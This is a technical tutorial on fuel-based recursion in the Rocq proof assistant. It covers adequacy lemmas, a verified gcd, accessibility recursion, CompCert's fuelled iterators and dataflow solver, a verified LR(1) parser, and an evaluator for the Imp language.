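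Nowak and Rusu define `while` loops as limits of this kind in their 2023 development, and they derive the link between termination and a finite amount of fuel from that definition. The limit is useful in proofs, but in general no program can compute it, because a program that returned `None` for every infinite loop would have to decide which loops are infinite.

Krauss also derives an induction rule for proving conditional theorems about the limit. To prove that every answer satisfies Q, the developer assumes that the recursive calls return only answers satisfying Q and shows that the body does too. The rule works because the first approximation always returns `None`, so it satisfies the theorem as `never` does, and each answer the limit returns also comes from some approximation. The same argument can't prove that a function returns an answer, because the first approximation doesn't return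 one.

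## How an adequacy lemma rules out the empty case

Monotonicity lemmas and conditional specifications both assume that the function returned `Some`. An adequacy lemma proves that, for every input in a stated domain, the function returns `Some` if it gets enough fuel.

### Three ways to state it

In the statements below, `valid x` means that x is in the domain, and `bound` is a fuel bound, a function that computes an amount of fuel from the input.

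```
some_fuel:    forall x, valid x -> exists n y, f n x = Some y

at_bound:     forall x, valid x -> exists y, f (bound x) x = Some y

above_bound:  forall x n, valid x -> bound x <= n ->
              exists y, f n x = Some y
```

`above_bound` implies `at_bound`, because n can be `bound x`, and `at_bound` implies `some_fuel`. `at_bound` also implies `above_bound` if f is monotone, but otherwise it may not. For example, a version of `gcd_f` that treats leftover fuel as an error would return `Some 6` on 48 and 18 with fuel 4, and `None` with fuel 5. It satisfies `at_bound` if the bound is the exact number of calls, but it doesn't satisfy `above_bound` for any bound.

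The function `never`, which always returns `None`, fails even the weakest of these statements:

```
Lemma never_inadequate : forall valid : nat -> Prop,
  (exists x, valid x) ->
  ~ (forall x, valid x -> exists n y, never n x = Some y).
Proof.
  intros valid [x Hx] H.
  destruct (H x Hx) as [n [y E]].
  unfold never in E. discriminate E.
Qed.
```

In the proof, applying the supposed adequacy lemma to a valid x gives `None = Some y`, which is a contradiction. The other two statements imply `some_fuel`, so `never` does not satisfy them either.

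The lemma assumes that at least one input is valid. If none is, every function satisfies all three statements, and the problem of vacuous theorems returns. Suppose a developer restricts gcd to pairs (a, b) where a is prime, b divides a, and 1 < b < a. No such pair exists, so `never` is adequate on this domain. The problem also returns if `valid x` is defined circularly to mean that f returns `Some` on x with some amount of fuel, because `some_fuel` is then true of every f.

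The definition of the domain should therefore not mention f, and the developer should prove that some typical input is in the domain. Nowak and Rusu prove that a program that measures a linked list terminates for every memory that holds a list of some length. A separate relation defines when a memory holds a list of a given length. The domain includes the empty list but excludes circular lists, which have no length. For an interpreter, a separate definition of the language's meaning can be used to define the domain.

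### A fuel bound for gcd_f

Every pair of numbers is valid for `gcd_f`, and b + 1 units of fuel are enough. The proof uses the fact that `a mod b` is less than b when b is not 0, which the proof of the conditional theorem does not use.

```
Lemma gcd_f_enough : forall n a b,
  b < n -> exists y, gcd_f n a b = Some y.
Proof.
  induction n as [| n' IH]; intros a b H.
  - inversion H.
  - simpl. destruct (Nat.eq_dec b 0) as [E | NE].
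    + exists a. reflexivity.
    + apply IH.
      exact (Nat.lt_le_trans _ _ _
               (Nat.mod_upper_bound a b NE) (le_S_n _ _ H)).
Qed.
```

The hypothesis `b < n` means the same as `S b <= n`, so this is `above_bound` with the bound b + 1. At fuel 0 the hypothesis is impossible, since no natural number is less than 0. At fuel `S n'`, the function returns `Some a` if b is 0. Otherwise it calls itself with fuel n' on b and `a mod b`. The induction hypothesis covers this call because `a mod b` is less than n', since `a mod b` is less than b and b is at most n'.

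Here the strongest statement is also the easiest to prove. The bound for 48 and 18 is 19, so the recursive call on 18 and 12 gets 18 units of fuel, although the bound for that pair is only 13. An induction hypothesis about exactly 13 units would not cover this call, and the developer would need the monotonicity lemma to get from 13 to 18.

The bound is loose for large numbers. If b is one million, it gives 1,000,001 units of fuel, yet no pair with b up to one million needs more than 30 calls. The worst cases are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, such as 144 and 89. Letouzey proves a linear bound like this one and a logarithmic bound for the older integer gcd in Rocq's library. The linear bound, labelled "weaker & easier" in his file, takes one lemma. For the logarithmic bound, he defines the Fibonacci numbers, proves that they are the worst case, and shows that twice the number of binary digits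 in the shrinking argument is always enough. One million has 20 binary digits, so this bound gives 40 units.

A proof of total correctness works with either bound, because it only needs the fuel to be sufficient. For `gcd_f`, the loose bound also adds almost no run time. Rocq already stores b as a chain of `S` constructors, and `S b` adds just one more. The function stops when its second argument reaches 0, however much fuel is left.

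### Total correctness and a wrapper without an option

The conditional theorem and the adequacy lemma together give total correctness:

```
Theorem gcd_f_total_at_bound : forall a b,
  exists y, gcd_f (S b) a b = Some y /\ is_gcd a b y.
Proof.
  intros a b.
  destruct (gcd_f_enough (S b) a b (Nat.lt_succ_diag_r b)) as [y E].
  exists y. split.
  - exact E.
  - exact (gcd_f_correct (S b) a b y E).
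Qed.
```

Adequacy supplies a y and a proof that the function returns it. That proof is the hypothesis `gcd_f_correct` was waiting for.

The wrapper can now return a plain number. It first needs the adequacy lemma in a slightly different form:

The adequacy lemma `gcd_f_enough` shows that `gcd_f` returns `Some y` for some `y` when its fuel exceeds `b`. The lemma below applies it with fuel `S b` to prove that `gcd_f (S b) a b` is never `None`. If the call did return `None`, rewriting with that assumption would give `None = Some y`, which `discriminate` rejects as a contradiction.

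```
Lemma gcd_f_some : forall a b, gcd_f (S b) a b <> None.
Proof.
  intros a b H.
  destruct (gcd_f_enough (S b) a b (Nat.lt_succ_diag_r b)) as [y E].
  rewrite H in E. discriminate E.
Qed.
```

Definition euclid (a b : nat) : nat :=
  match gcd_f (S b) a b as r return r <> None -> nat with
  | Some y => fun _ => y
  | None => fun H => match H eq_refl with end
  end (gcd_f_some a b).
```

The `return` clause turns each branch into a function that takes a proof that the result r is not `None`. In the `None` branch, this would be a proof H that `None` differs from itself. Applying H to `eq_refl`, the proof that `None` equals itself, gives a proof of `False`. A match on a proof of `False` has no cases, so the developer need not invent a number for this branch. The last line supplies the proof that r is not `None`.

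```
Theorem euclid_correct : forall a b, is_gcd a b (euclid a b).
Proof.
  intros a b. unfold euclid.
  generalize (gcd_f_some a b).
  destruct (gcd_f (S b) a b) as [y |] eqn:E; intros H.
  - exact (gcd_f_correct (S b) a b y E).
  - destruct (H eq_refl).
Qed.
```

This theorem has no hypothesis about fuel or `Some`, and callers of `euclid` do not need to know that it uses fuel. `Compute euclid 48 18` gives 6 even though the proof of `gcd_f_some` ends with `Qed`, because the `Some` branch does not use the proof.

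A simpler wrapper returns 0 in the `None` branch, and a separate theorem shows that the branch never runs. Rocq accepts this wrapper even if the fuel is too low, so its correctness depends on the developer proving the theorem. With `euclid`, by contrast, a developer who passes `b` instead of `S b` cannot finish the definition, because the required version of `gcd_f_some` is false.

In *Proof Pearl*, Charguéraud defines a wrapper, `fixn`, for any function with a decreasing measure, which is a natural number computed from the input that falls at every recursive call. `fixn` takes the function's body and the measure, and runs the fuelled function with one more unit of fuel than the measure of the input. For gcd the measure is b, so the fuel is again b + 1. If the fuel runs out, `fixn` returns an arbitrary value instead of `None`, but the proof that the measure decreases shows that this value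 never affects the result. `fixn` computes the measure only once, whereas another operator in the paper compares the new input with the old one at every call, which can make a linear-time function quadratic.

### When the proof gives no usable number

`some_fuel` guarantees that enough fuel exists, but a running program cannot read the amount out of the proof. Rocq rejects the attempt:

```
Fail Definition fuel_for (a b : nat)
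  (H : exists n y, gcd_f n a b = Some y) : nat :=
  match H with ex_intro _ n _ => n end.
```

Rocq removes proofs when it translates a program into OCaml, so it does not let a program's result depend on a number that occurs only inside a proof.

The program can search for the number instead. It runs f with fuel 0, 1, 2 and so on until it gets `Some`. The search is a recursive function, so it needs a termination argument, which `some_fuel` provides. Coq's library file *ConstructiveEpsilon* does this search for any property P of natural numbers that a program can test. It recurses on a proof that is a chain going up by one from 0 to a number satisfying P. For 48 and 18, P n is `gcd_f n 48 18 <> None`. If the existence proof used the bound 19, the chain has 19 steps. The search tests P at 0, and each time the test fails, it moves to the next number and the rest of the chain. Rocq accepts the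 recursion because the rest of the chain is a structural part of the proof. The search stops at 4, the smallest amount of fuel that works, and returns 4 as an ordinary number. The OCaml version omits the chain and runs as a loop with no upper limit.

Trying every amount is slow for long computations. A gcd that needs n calls uses n(n + 1)/2 units in total, or 465 for n = 30. For a monotone function, the search can try powers of two instead, which uses 61 units for n = 30 and always fewer than 3n.

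### Bounds too large to store

Numbers of type `nat` are unary, with one constructor per unit, but Rocq's library also has binary integers, where 2^64 takes only 65 digits. A gcd function on these integers could not use the bound b + 1 for an input that large, because the fuel would need more than 18 quintillion constructors. Letouzey's logarithmic bound avoids this problem, which justifies the extra lemmas it needs.

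Storing the fuel itself in binary saves the memory, but a recursive function that subtracts 1 from a binary counter needs its own termination proof. Rocq's guard condition accepts a recursive call only on a structural part of the argument, and the parts of 8 (binary 1000) are 4, 2 and 1, not 7. CompCert, which limits some of its loops to 10^12 steps, counts in binary and includes such a proof.

Another solution is to let each unit of fuel double the number of steps.

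```
Fixpoint gcd_steps (k a b : nat) : nat * nat :=
  match k with
  | 0 => if Nat.eq_dec b 0 then (a, b) else (b, a mod b)
  | S k' =>
      let (a', b') := gcd_steps k' a b in
      if Nat.eq_dec b' 0 then (a', b') else gcd_steps k' a' b'
  end.
```

With fuel k, this function performs up to 2^k steps of Euclid's algorithm and returns the current pair. If the second number is 0, the computation has finished and the first number is the answer. On 48 and 18, fuel 1 gives (12, 6), which is unfinished, and fuel 2 gives (6, 0). An induction on k shows that the second number either reaches 0 or falls by at least 2^k. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, 20 units of fuel are enough when the second input is at most one million. The proof does not use Fibonacci numbers. The method is less direct for functions such as merge sort that combine the results of their recursive calls, because they have no single intermediate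 state to pass from one half of the run to the next.

Lean avoids building the fuel in full. In *Well-founded recursion on Nat*, a thread started by Velleman (2026), Robin Arnez explains that when a recursive function's measure is a natural number, Lean now gives the function fuel based on that measure. Evaluation removes one unit each time it reaches a recursive call, so fuel with 1,046 digits causes no trouble if the computation is short. An example in the thread computes the gcd of the 5000th and 5001st Fibonacci numbers in about a second.

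A drawback of the change is that Lean no longer accepts the equation `mygcd a (n + 1) = mygcd (n + 1) (a % (n + 1))` just by evaluating both sides. After one step, the left side has the fuel left over from its first call, while the right side starts with fuel based on `a % (n + 1)`. These amounts usually differ, so the equation needs a proof that both are enough and give the same answer.

### Recursion on a proof of accessibility

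Leroy argued in 2024 for dropping the counter and recursing on a termination proof. Rocq's *Library Coq.Init.Wf* defines the kind of proof he uses. `Acc R x` means that x is accessible: no infinite chain starts at x and keeps going down in the relation R. The only way to build a proof of it is with the constructor `Acc_intro`, which needs an accessibility proof for every y below x. When R is "less than", the proof for 18 therefore contains a proof for each number from 0 to 17. Leroy's gcd, with slightly different names, recurses on such a proof for b:

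```
Fixpoint gcd_rec (a b : nat) (p : Acc lt b) {struct p} : nat :=
  match Nat.eq_dec b 0 with
  | left _ => a
  | right Hb =>
      gcd_rec b (a mod b)
        (Acc_inv p (Nat.mod_upper_bound a b Hb))
  end.
```

Definition gcd_acc (a b : nat) : nat := gcd_rec a b (lt_wf b).
```

`Acc_inv` takes a proof that a number is smaller and extracts the part of the accessibility proof for that number. The proof that the number is smaller is the library lemma that `a mod b` is less than b, which `gcd_f_enough` also uses. `lt_wf b` is the library's proof that b is accessible. The function returns a plain number, so it has no `None` case and needs no adequacy lemma.

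Vacuous theorems are still possible, however, if nobody can supply the accessibility proof. Rocq accepts this function, which counts upwards forever:

```
Fixpoint up (n : nat) (p : Acc gt n) {struct p} : False :=
  up (S n) (Acc_inv p (Nat.lt_succ_diag_r n)).
```

With "greater than" as the relation, no natural number is accessible, so nobody can call `up`. Any theorem about `up n p` is therefore vacuously true, like the theorems about `never`. A wrapper such as `gcd_acc` rules this out by constructing the accessibility proof for every input.

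Leroy asks four things of a method: readable definitions, properties that are easy to prove afterwards, no axioms, and clean OCaml code. He compared five existing methods, not including fuel, and found that only the legacy `Function` command did well on all four. A fuelled function does well on the first three, but its OCaml code still carries the counter and checks it at every call, whereas the OCaml code for `gcd_rec` is the ordinary Euclidean algorithm.

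Leroy proves properties of such a function by induction on b, assuming the property for all smaller numbers, and then takes the accessibility proof apart so that Rocq can unfold one call. Induction on the accessibility proof itself causes technical problems. At the RocqPL workshop in January 2026, Geuvers and Pennings presented *A systematic approach to "Well-founded recursion done right"*, which turns the method into a design pattern for definitions and proofs. In Pennings's earlier tutorial, the developer writes the direct definition, chooses the relation, adds the accessibility argument, and proves as separate lemmas that each recursive call decreases under that relation. Rocq can then use these lemmas automatically in both the definition and later proofs.

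Pennings applied this to quicksort and to an algorithm that rebalances search trees. The second example is harder because some recursive calls receive a rearranged tree with the same number of nodes. Pennings found a measure that decreases with each call, the number of nodes that hang to the left of the path of right-hand branches from the root.

Evaluation inside Rocq can get stuck on an accessibility proof that ends with `Qed`. The widely used Rocq library stdpp works around this with a trick it credits to Georges Gonthier, which puts extra `Acc_intro` constructors in front of the proof. The generating function calls itself twice at each level, so level n supplies 2^n − 1 constructors, and Rocq creates them only as evaluation needs them. Level 32 supplies more than four billion, which is more than any practical computation will use up, according to the library's comments. These constructors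 act as fuel. If they run out, evaluation gets stuck at the original proof rather than returning `None` or a wrong answer, and theorems about the function stay true and useful.

The Rocq 9.0 test *vm_extgcd.v* runs a version of Euclid's algorithm that uses "fuel-assisted" recursion. Its inputs are 2 and 2^19937 − 1, a number with 6,002 digits, and it should finish in under a second. The algorithm needs only a few steps because one input is 2, so the test checks that a huge input does not by itself slow evaluation, as it would if Rocq had to build unary fuel of that size.

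### Choosing between the two methods

The termination argument takes about as much work with fuel as with accessibility recursion. By Charguéraud's rule, adding one to Pennings's measure for the tree algorithm would give a fuel bound, and the developer would have to prove the same inequality. Fuel also needs an adequacy lemma and a wrapper, while accessibility recursion needs an extra argument that clutters definitions and proof goals. Pennings rates the readability of definitions by accessibility recursion as adequate rather than good, and recommends the Equations plugin unless clean OCaml code is important.

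Accessibility recursion takes less work when the code will run outside Rocq, or when no numerical bound is available. One of Leroy's examples applies an operator repeatedly until its result stops changing. He assumes only that no sequence of results can increase forever, which gives no formula for the number of steps. With fuel, a developer could prove by induction that some amount is enough for each starting point, but would then have to search for that amount.

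Fuel takes less work when the developer wants to run the function before working out why it terminates, or may never prove that it does. The developer can add `gcd_f_enough` later without changing `gcd_f` or its conditional theorem, whereas Rocq accepts `gcd_rec` only with a proof that `a mod b` is smaller than `b`.

The Braga method, which Larchey-Wendling and Monin described in 2021, separates the program from its termination proof without using fuel. An example from Verimag, a French computer science laboratory, counts how many times a function g can be applied before it returns `None`. For some g, the count never ends. The example's domain predicate has one rule for each case of the program. `None` is in the domain, and `Some x` is in the domain if `g x` is. The program recurses on a proof that its input is in the domain, so Rocq accepts it before anyone has shown which inputs are in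 the domain.

The file then proves that a second version, which keeps a running total, gives the same count on every input in the domain. This theorem has the same weakness as a conditional specification. If g always returns `Some`, only `None` is in the domain, and the theorem shows only that both programs return 0 on `None`. To learn more about a particular g, a developer must prove that other inputs are in the domain, just as an adequacy lemma is needed for a fuelled function.

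## Bounded iteration and conditional correctness in CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers wrote most of it in Rocq's language and proved that the assembly code it generates behaves like the C program. Version 3.16 generates code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors (CompCert, 2025). Several of the compiler's passes analyse a program by repeating a step until nothing changes. The developers were confident that this repetition always ends but did not prove it. Instead, they gave the loop 10^12 units of fuel and proved a theorem about its result that applies only if the loop finishes before the fuel runs out.

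### The step function

The Iteration module in CompCert describes a loop by a step function of type `A -> B + A`, where A is the type of the loop's states and B the type of its result. A value of type `B + A` is either `inl b`, which ends the loop with the result b, or `inr a'`, which gives the next state. Euclid's algorithm looks like this in the same style:

```
Definition gcd_step (s : nat * nat) : nat + nat * nat :=
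  let (a, b) := s in
  if Nat.eq_dec b 0 then inl a else inr (b, a mod b).
```

Starting from (48, 18), the step function gives the states (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and the fourth call returns `inl 6`.

The module has three iterators that run such a step function. The first, `WfIter`, requires a well-founded order on the states and a proof that every new state is smaller than the last. It recurses on an accessibility proof, as Leroy's gcd does, and returns a plain value of type `B`. For `gcd_step`, the developer would compare states by their second number.

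Each iterator comes with a theorem called `iterate_prop`. To use it, the developer chooses a property P of states and a property Q of results, and proves one fact about the step function: from any state that satisfies P, a step leads either to a result that satisfies Q or to another state that satisfies P. For `gcd_step`, P could be "this pair has the same common divisors as 48 and 18", and Q "this number is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18". The theorem then extends the fact from one step to the whole loop. Its conclusion differs between the first two iterators:

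```
WfIter:    forall a, P a -> Q (iterate a)
PrimIter:  forall a b, iterate a = Some b -> P a -> Q b
```

The `WfIter` version specifies total correctness, while the `PrimIter` version is conditional, so it holds vacuously for any start state on which the iterator returns `None`.

### A trillion units of fuel

`PrimIter` accepts any step function without requiring an order or a termination proof. It runs the loop with a binary counter that starts at 10^12 and falls by one at each step. The counter's termination proof does not depend on the step function.

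The iterator returns `None` when the counter reaches 1, before it calls the step function again, so a loop can call it at most 10^12 − 1 times. `gcd_step` would reach this limit only on a number with more than 200 billion digits.

The `PrimIter` part of the module ends with `iterate_prop` and contains no adequacy lemma. A general one would need an assumption about the step function, because some step functions never return `inl`. For example, a developer could prove the following from a measure m that falls at each step:

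```
forall m : A -> Z,
  (forall a, 0 <= m a) ->
  (forall a a', step a = inr a' -> m a' < m a) ->
  forall a, m a < 999999999999 ->
  exists b, iterate a = Some b
```

Here `Z` is the type of integers. A loop that starts with measure k makes at most k + 1 calls, so the last hypothesis ensures that the calls fit within the limit. This hypothesis is necessary because the fuel is a constant and a long enough loop will exceed it.

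A comment in the module explains that, in several parts of the compiler, the developers found it "very painful" to define a suitable order and prove that the states decrease. They knew informally that the loops terminate, so they set the fuel to a very large constant and expected it never to run out in practice. They add that their proofs also cover the case in which it does run out, and show that nothing bad happens.

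An earlier edition of the module, CompCert's *Library Iteration*, contains almost the same comment. In that edition, `PrimIter` also had an interface, `ITER`, which listed only the function `iterate` and the theorem `iterate_prop`, so other files could use nothing else about the iterator. An iterator that always returns `None` fits the same interface, because `iterate_prop` is vacuously true of it. Replacing `PrimIter` with such an iterator would have left every proof that relied on the interface valid. The current module has dropped `ITER`, so a proof in another file can now unfold `PrimIter.iterate` and show that a particular loop returns an answer.

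### The limit of all amounts of fuel

The third iterator, `GenIter`, has no fixed amount of fuel. The module first defines `iter n`, which runs the loop for at most n steps, and proves that it is monotone:

```
Definition B_le (x y : option B) : Prop := x = None \/ y = x.

Lemma iter_monot : forall p q, (p <= q)%nat ->
  forall a, B_le (iter p a) (iter q a).
```

(The original wraps the last line in a definition called `F_le`.) The proof is by induction on p and uses the lemma that if one way of continuing the loop is at most as defined as another, it remains so after a single step is added before each.

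`GenIter.iterate` returns the limit of `iter 0`, `iter 1`, `iter 2` and so on. The proof that this value exists for every start state needs the law of excluded middle, the axiom that every statement is either true or false. Either some n gives an answer or none does, and if none does, the value is `None`. A second axiom then turns the proof that exactly one such value exists into the value itself. Like other such limits, the function is useful in proofs but does not compute.

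`GenIter` has the same conditional `iterate_prop` as `PrimIter`. It also has lemmas showing that if `iter n a` is `Some b` for some `n`, then `iterate a` is `Some b`. A version that always returned `None` would not satisfy this for `gcd_step`. `PrimIter` also returns the loop's result whenever the loop finishes within the limit, but the module does not state this.

| | `WfIter` | `PrimIter` | `GenIter` |
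|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | a decreasing order on states | nothing | two axioms |
| Runs as a program | yes | yes | no |
| Meaning of `None` | no such case | no result within 10^12 − 1 steps | no result after any number of steps |

### The dataflow solver

CompCert uses `PrimIter` for dataflow analysis, which computes a fact about each point in a program. Constant propagation, for instance, finds the variables whose values the compiler can work out in advance. Suppose the program is this loop:

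```
1: x := 0
2: if x < 10 then go to 3 else go to 4
3: x := x + 1; go to 2
4: return x
```

The analysis keeps a list of instructions whose effects it still has to pass on, starting with instruction 1. It takes one from the list, works out what holds after it, and combines this with what it already recorded for the instructions that can follow. If a record changes, that instruction goes back on the list. Taken in the order in which they join the list, the instructions have these effects:

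```
take 1:  2 gets x = 0
take 2:  3 and 4 get x = 0
take 3:  2 changes from x = 0 to x unknown
take 4:  nothing follows it
take 2:  3 and 4 change to x unknown
take 3:  2 does not change
take 4:  nothing follows it
```

On the eighth call, the list is empty, so the step function returns the records. This is Kildall's algorithm, and CompCert's *Module Kildall* defines its main solver as `PrimIter.iterate` applied to a step function of this kind.

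Informally, this analysis terminates because an instruction joins the list only when its record changes, and each record can change only a limited number of times. The record changes once when the analysis first reaches the instruction, and after that at most once per variable, when the variable goes from a constant to unknown. With N instructions and V variables, the solver therefore makes at most N(V + 1) + 1 calls. That is about 100 million for 10,000 instructions and 10,000 variables, far below the limit. A program with 10^12 instructions in a row would exceed it, so an adequacy lemma for this solver would need a condition on the program's size.

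However, the solver is generic, and the argument does not hold for every analysis. Suppose an analysis records a range for x instead of a constant. At instruction 2 the range would grow from 0–0 to 0–1, 0–2 and so on, because the analysis ignores the test `x < 10`. With unbounded integers, the range would still be growing when the fuel ran out. CompCert's interface for analyses allows this. It requires an order on the facts, a way to combine two of them and a test for equality, but no proof that a fact can change only finitely many times.

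The equality test that the solver uses to decide whether a record has changed can also prevent termination by itself. The correctness proofs need only that if the test returns true, the two facts are equal, so every theorem about the solver would remain true even if a faulty test always returned false. With that test, the solver would put instruction 2 back on the list every time it processed instruction 3, and it would do the same in any program with a reachable loop.

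These theorems all assume that the solver returned `Some res`. They state that the result satisfies the analysis's constraints and accounts for what holds on entry to the function, and that certain properties of individual facts carry over to it. The interfaces for the forward and backward solvers contain no theorem that a result exists. Rocq also hides the definition of the backward solver from other files, as it once did for `PrimIter`. Unless the interface changed, a pass that uses this solver could not prove that its analysis returns an answer.

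Another solver in the module sacrifices precision by keeping no information at points where several paths meet. It also runs on `PrimIter`, but its termination argument is easier. An instruction where paths meet joins the list once, at the start, and any other instruction joins only when the solver processes its single predecessor. The solver therefore processes each instruction at most once. An adequacy lemma looks much easier to prove here than the comment suggests for the general case.

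### What the compiler does with None

According to the comment in the Iteration module, if the analysis returns `None`, constant propagation and common subexpression elimination are turned off, while register allocation makes compilation fail.

Register allocation decides which of a program's temporary values go into the processor's registers and which into memory. The pass has changed since the developers wrote the comment, but it still fails in this case. In the older version, CompCert's *Library Allocation*, an analysis found which values the program would still need at each point, and the pass used the result to assign registers. If the analysis returned `None`, the compiler reported "Liveness analysis failure".

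In CompCert's current source, *Module Allocation* leaves register allocation to an unverified OCaml program and checks the result. The check uses a solver that works backwards through the function and collects equations such as "temporary 7 has the same value as register 3", which must hold for the new code to behave like the old. If the solver returns `None`, the compiler stops with the message "allocation analysis diverges". If the solver finishes but the equations cannot hold, the message is "invalid register allocation". The two failures stay separate because the solver treats an invalid allocation as a computed result and returns `Some` with an error inside.

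This analysis also illustrates why the developers avoided termination proofs. The facts are sets of equations, and a set can keep growing as long as there are new equations to add. A proof would have to show that the check can produce only finitely many distinct equations for a given function. It would have to cover every kind of instruction the check handles, including those that split a 64-bit value across two registers.

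An optimisation pass can safely return its input unchanged instead of failing, because its input and output are in the same language. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes this approach for a compiler that checks each optimised program and returns the original if the check fails. Such a pass always returns a program, so the theorem that it preserves the program's behaviour is never vacuous. But a pass that never optimises anything also satisfies the theorem. If a change to CompCert made an analysis always return `None`, users would get correct but slower code, and no proof would fail.

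### The compiler's own conditional theorem

The theorem about the whole compiler has the same form as `iterate_prop`. In Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, it amounts to the following, with names added for readability:

```
forall S C B,
  compile S = OK C ->
  runs S B -> ~ wrong B ->
  runs C B
```

S is the source program, C is the compiled code, and B is a behaviour. A behaviour consists of the program's input and output and whether it stops, runs forever or goes wrong. "Going wrong" covers undefined operations, such as reading past the end of an array. If compilation succeeds and S does not go wrong, C behaves exactly as S does. The theorem covers programs that run forever, so it is conditional on the compiler returning an answer but not on the compiled program stopping.

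Leroy points out that a compiler that always reports an error, "although useless", meets this definition of a verified compiler. He treats success on the programs people want to compile as a matter of implementation quality, to be settled by methods such as testing. Formal verification needs to establish that the compiler never silently produces incorrect code. The longer paper repeats this argument almost verbatim.

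The definition also makes the proof modular. Leroy's compiler has 14 passes, and each pass runs only if the one before it succeeded. If every pass satisfies the conditional theorem, so does the whole chain. If one pass always fails, the compiler fails on every program, and the theorem about the chain is still true.

### Whether testing is enough

Leroy's position is strong for someone who has just compiled a program. The theorem assumes that `compile S` returned `OK C`, and the user has seen that it did, so the theorem's guarantee applies in full to the compiled code. A proof that compilation succeeds on all other programs would not strengthen that guarantee. The position is weaker for a function that runs inside a finished product, because the function receives new inputs after the developers have stopped testing.

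It is also impossible to prove an adequacy lemma for the whole compiler. The source program may contain a type error, in which case the compiler should reject it. The current allocation pass calls an external allocator that is declared in Rocq with only a type, so a proof cannot rule out that the allocator returns an error on every function. Nobody could therefore prove in Rocq that this pass succeeds, even with unlimited fuel.

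These objections do not apply to a lemma about the solver alone, and that lemma would turn the developers' informal knowledge into a theorem. It would have caught the faulty equality test, but compiling almost any program with a loop would have caught it too. The compiler would have appeared to hang, because using up the fuel of 10^12 steps at a microsecond each takes more than eleven days. The lemma would help most with bugs that appear only on unusual programs, which tests can miss. It would require a separate bound for each analysis, because the solver itself does not guarantee termination.

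The trade-off seems reasonable for CompCert. A missing lemma can result in a failed or slow compilation, or a skipped optimisation. The skipped optimisation is the weak point in the argument, because users get no sign that the fuel ran out. Measuring the speed of the compiled code would reveal it, but only if someone compares versions.

### A parser with a completeness theorem

Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy (2012), in *Validating LR(1) Parsers*, did prove that the fuel is sufficient in another part of the compiler, the parser, which turns the text of a program into a tree that the rest of the compiler can process. They built a verified parser for C and used it to replace the unverified one in CompCert 1.9. They generated it with Menhir, a tool that turns a grammar into a parser (Pottier and Régis-Gianas, 2026, *Menhir Reference Manual*).

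The generated parser is a table that a small interpreter, written in Rocq, follows. The interpreter keeps a stack and looks at most one token ahead, where a token is a word or symbol of the program. A "shift" moves the next token onto the stack, and a "reduce" replaces the pieces of a phrase on top of the stack with the phrase itself. Suppose a sum is either a number, or a sum followed by a plus sign and a number. The input `1 + 2` then leads to these actions:

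```
shift 1
reduce 1 to a sum
shift +
shift 2
reduce sum + 2 to a sum
accept
```

A reduction does not always shorten the stack, since the second action above replaces one item with one item. Some tables make the interpreter perform such reductions forever. Jourdan and colleagues therefore gave the interpreter a fuel argument, and each action uses one unit. The interpreter has separate results for a successful parse, a rejected input, running out of fuel, and an internal error, which indicates a fault in the table.

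Jourdan and colleagues first prove that if the parser accepts an input and returns a value, the grammar allows that input and gives it that value. They call this conditional theorem soundness, and it holds for every parser table, including one that rejects every input. Their completeness theorem covers the other direction for tables that pass an automatic check. Its domain is the set of inputs that the grammar allows, which does not depend on the parser. For every such input, there is a number n0 such that, with at least n0 units of fuel, the parser either returns the correct value or reports an internal error. A second check on the table rules out internal errors.

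The Rocq version is more precise because it gives n0 as the size of the input's derivation tree, which records how the grammar builds the input. The parser performs one shift or reduction for each node of this tree. In the example, the tree has five nodes, three for the tokens and two for the sums. The theorem also shows that n0 is the smallest sufficient amount of fuel, since with any less the parser reports that it ran out.

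Together with the check for internal errors, this means that the parser accepts a valid input if it has enough fuel and otherwise reports that it ran out. It never returns "reject" for a valid input, so a caller who sees that result can conclude that the grammar does not allow the input. A caller who gets `None` from `PrimIter` cannot draw a similar conclusion.

The proof of completeness took about 700 lines, compared with about 200 for soundness, and the check itself took some 200 more. Much of this work concerns whether the parser takes the right action rather than whether it has enough fuel. The check runs once, when the developers build the compiler, and took 15 seconds on a C grammar with 263 rules.

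A caller can't determine n0 from the input before parsing, because n0 depends on the derivation tree that the parser has to find, so in practice the caller supplies far more fuel than any real program needs. A change log for Menhir in Debian's source archive records that the generated parser now takes the logarithm of the maximum number of steps, and gives 50 as an example. If the logarithm is to base 2, as in the doubling function `gcd_steps`, Rocq can store the fuel argument as 50 constructors, and the parser can take about 10^15 steps, a thousand times as many as `PrimIter` allows.

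The theorem does not guarantee that the parser stops on invalid input. Aho and Ullman proved termination for parsers that use the original form of LR(1) table, which report an error as soon as no continuation could make the input valid. Most generators merge parts of that table to save space, and the parser may then perform extra reductions before it detects the error. Jourdan and colleagues report that a table can pass both of their checks and still make the parser run forever on an invalid input. No amount of fuel is enough for such an input, and with a limit of 2^50 steps the parser would take 13 days to run out, even at a billion steps a second.

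## Interpreters for languages whose programs may run forever

An interpreter may have to run a legal program that never stops, such as `while true do skip end`, so an adequacy lemma that covers every program is false. The developer has to restrict the lemma to programs that terminate.

No Rocq function can compute, for every terminating program and starting memory, an amount of fuel that is enough. If one could, running the interpreter with that amount would show whether a program terminates. `Some` would mean that it does, and `None` that it runs forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for a language that can express every computation. With axioms like those behind CompCert's `GenIter`, a developer could still define such a bound, but not compute it.

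Only the weakest form of adequacy remains, namely that for every terminating program, some amount of fuel is enough. This would be circular if the interpreter itself defined which programs terminate, so developers define the language's meaning a second time, usually as a relation.

### The Imp evaluator

Imp, the small language in Software Foundations, has assignments, sequences, conditionals and `while` loops, and its variables hold natural numbers. The relation `st =[ c ]=> st'` means that command c, started in memory `st`, ends in memory `st'`. Relations of this kind, which link a program directly to its final result, are called big-step semantics. Two of the rules are for loops:

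```
| E_WhileFalse : forall b st c,
    beval st b = false ->
    st =[ while b do c end ]=> st
| E_WhileTrue : forall st st' st'' b c,
    beval st b = true ->
    st  =[ c ]=> st' ->
    st' =[ while b do c end ]=> st'' ->
    st  =[ while b do c end ]=> st''
```

`beval st b` is the value of the test `b` in memory `st`. Rocq accepts the rules without a termination argument because they define a relation rather than a function. Every derivation is finite, so a program that never ends has no final memory.

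The evaluator, `ceval_step st c i`, takes the fuel as its last argument. With fuel `S i'`, it handles a loop c like this:

```
| <{ while b1 do c1 end }> =>
    if beval st b1
    then match ceval_step st c1 i' with
         | Some st' => ceval_step st' c i'
         | None => None
         end
    else Some st
```

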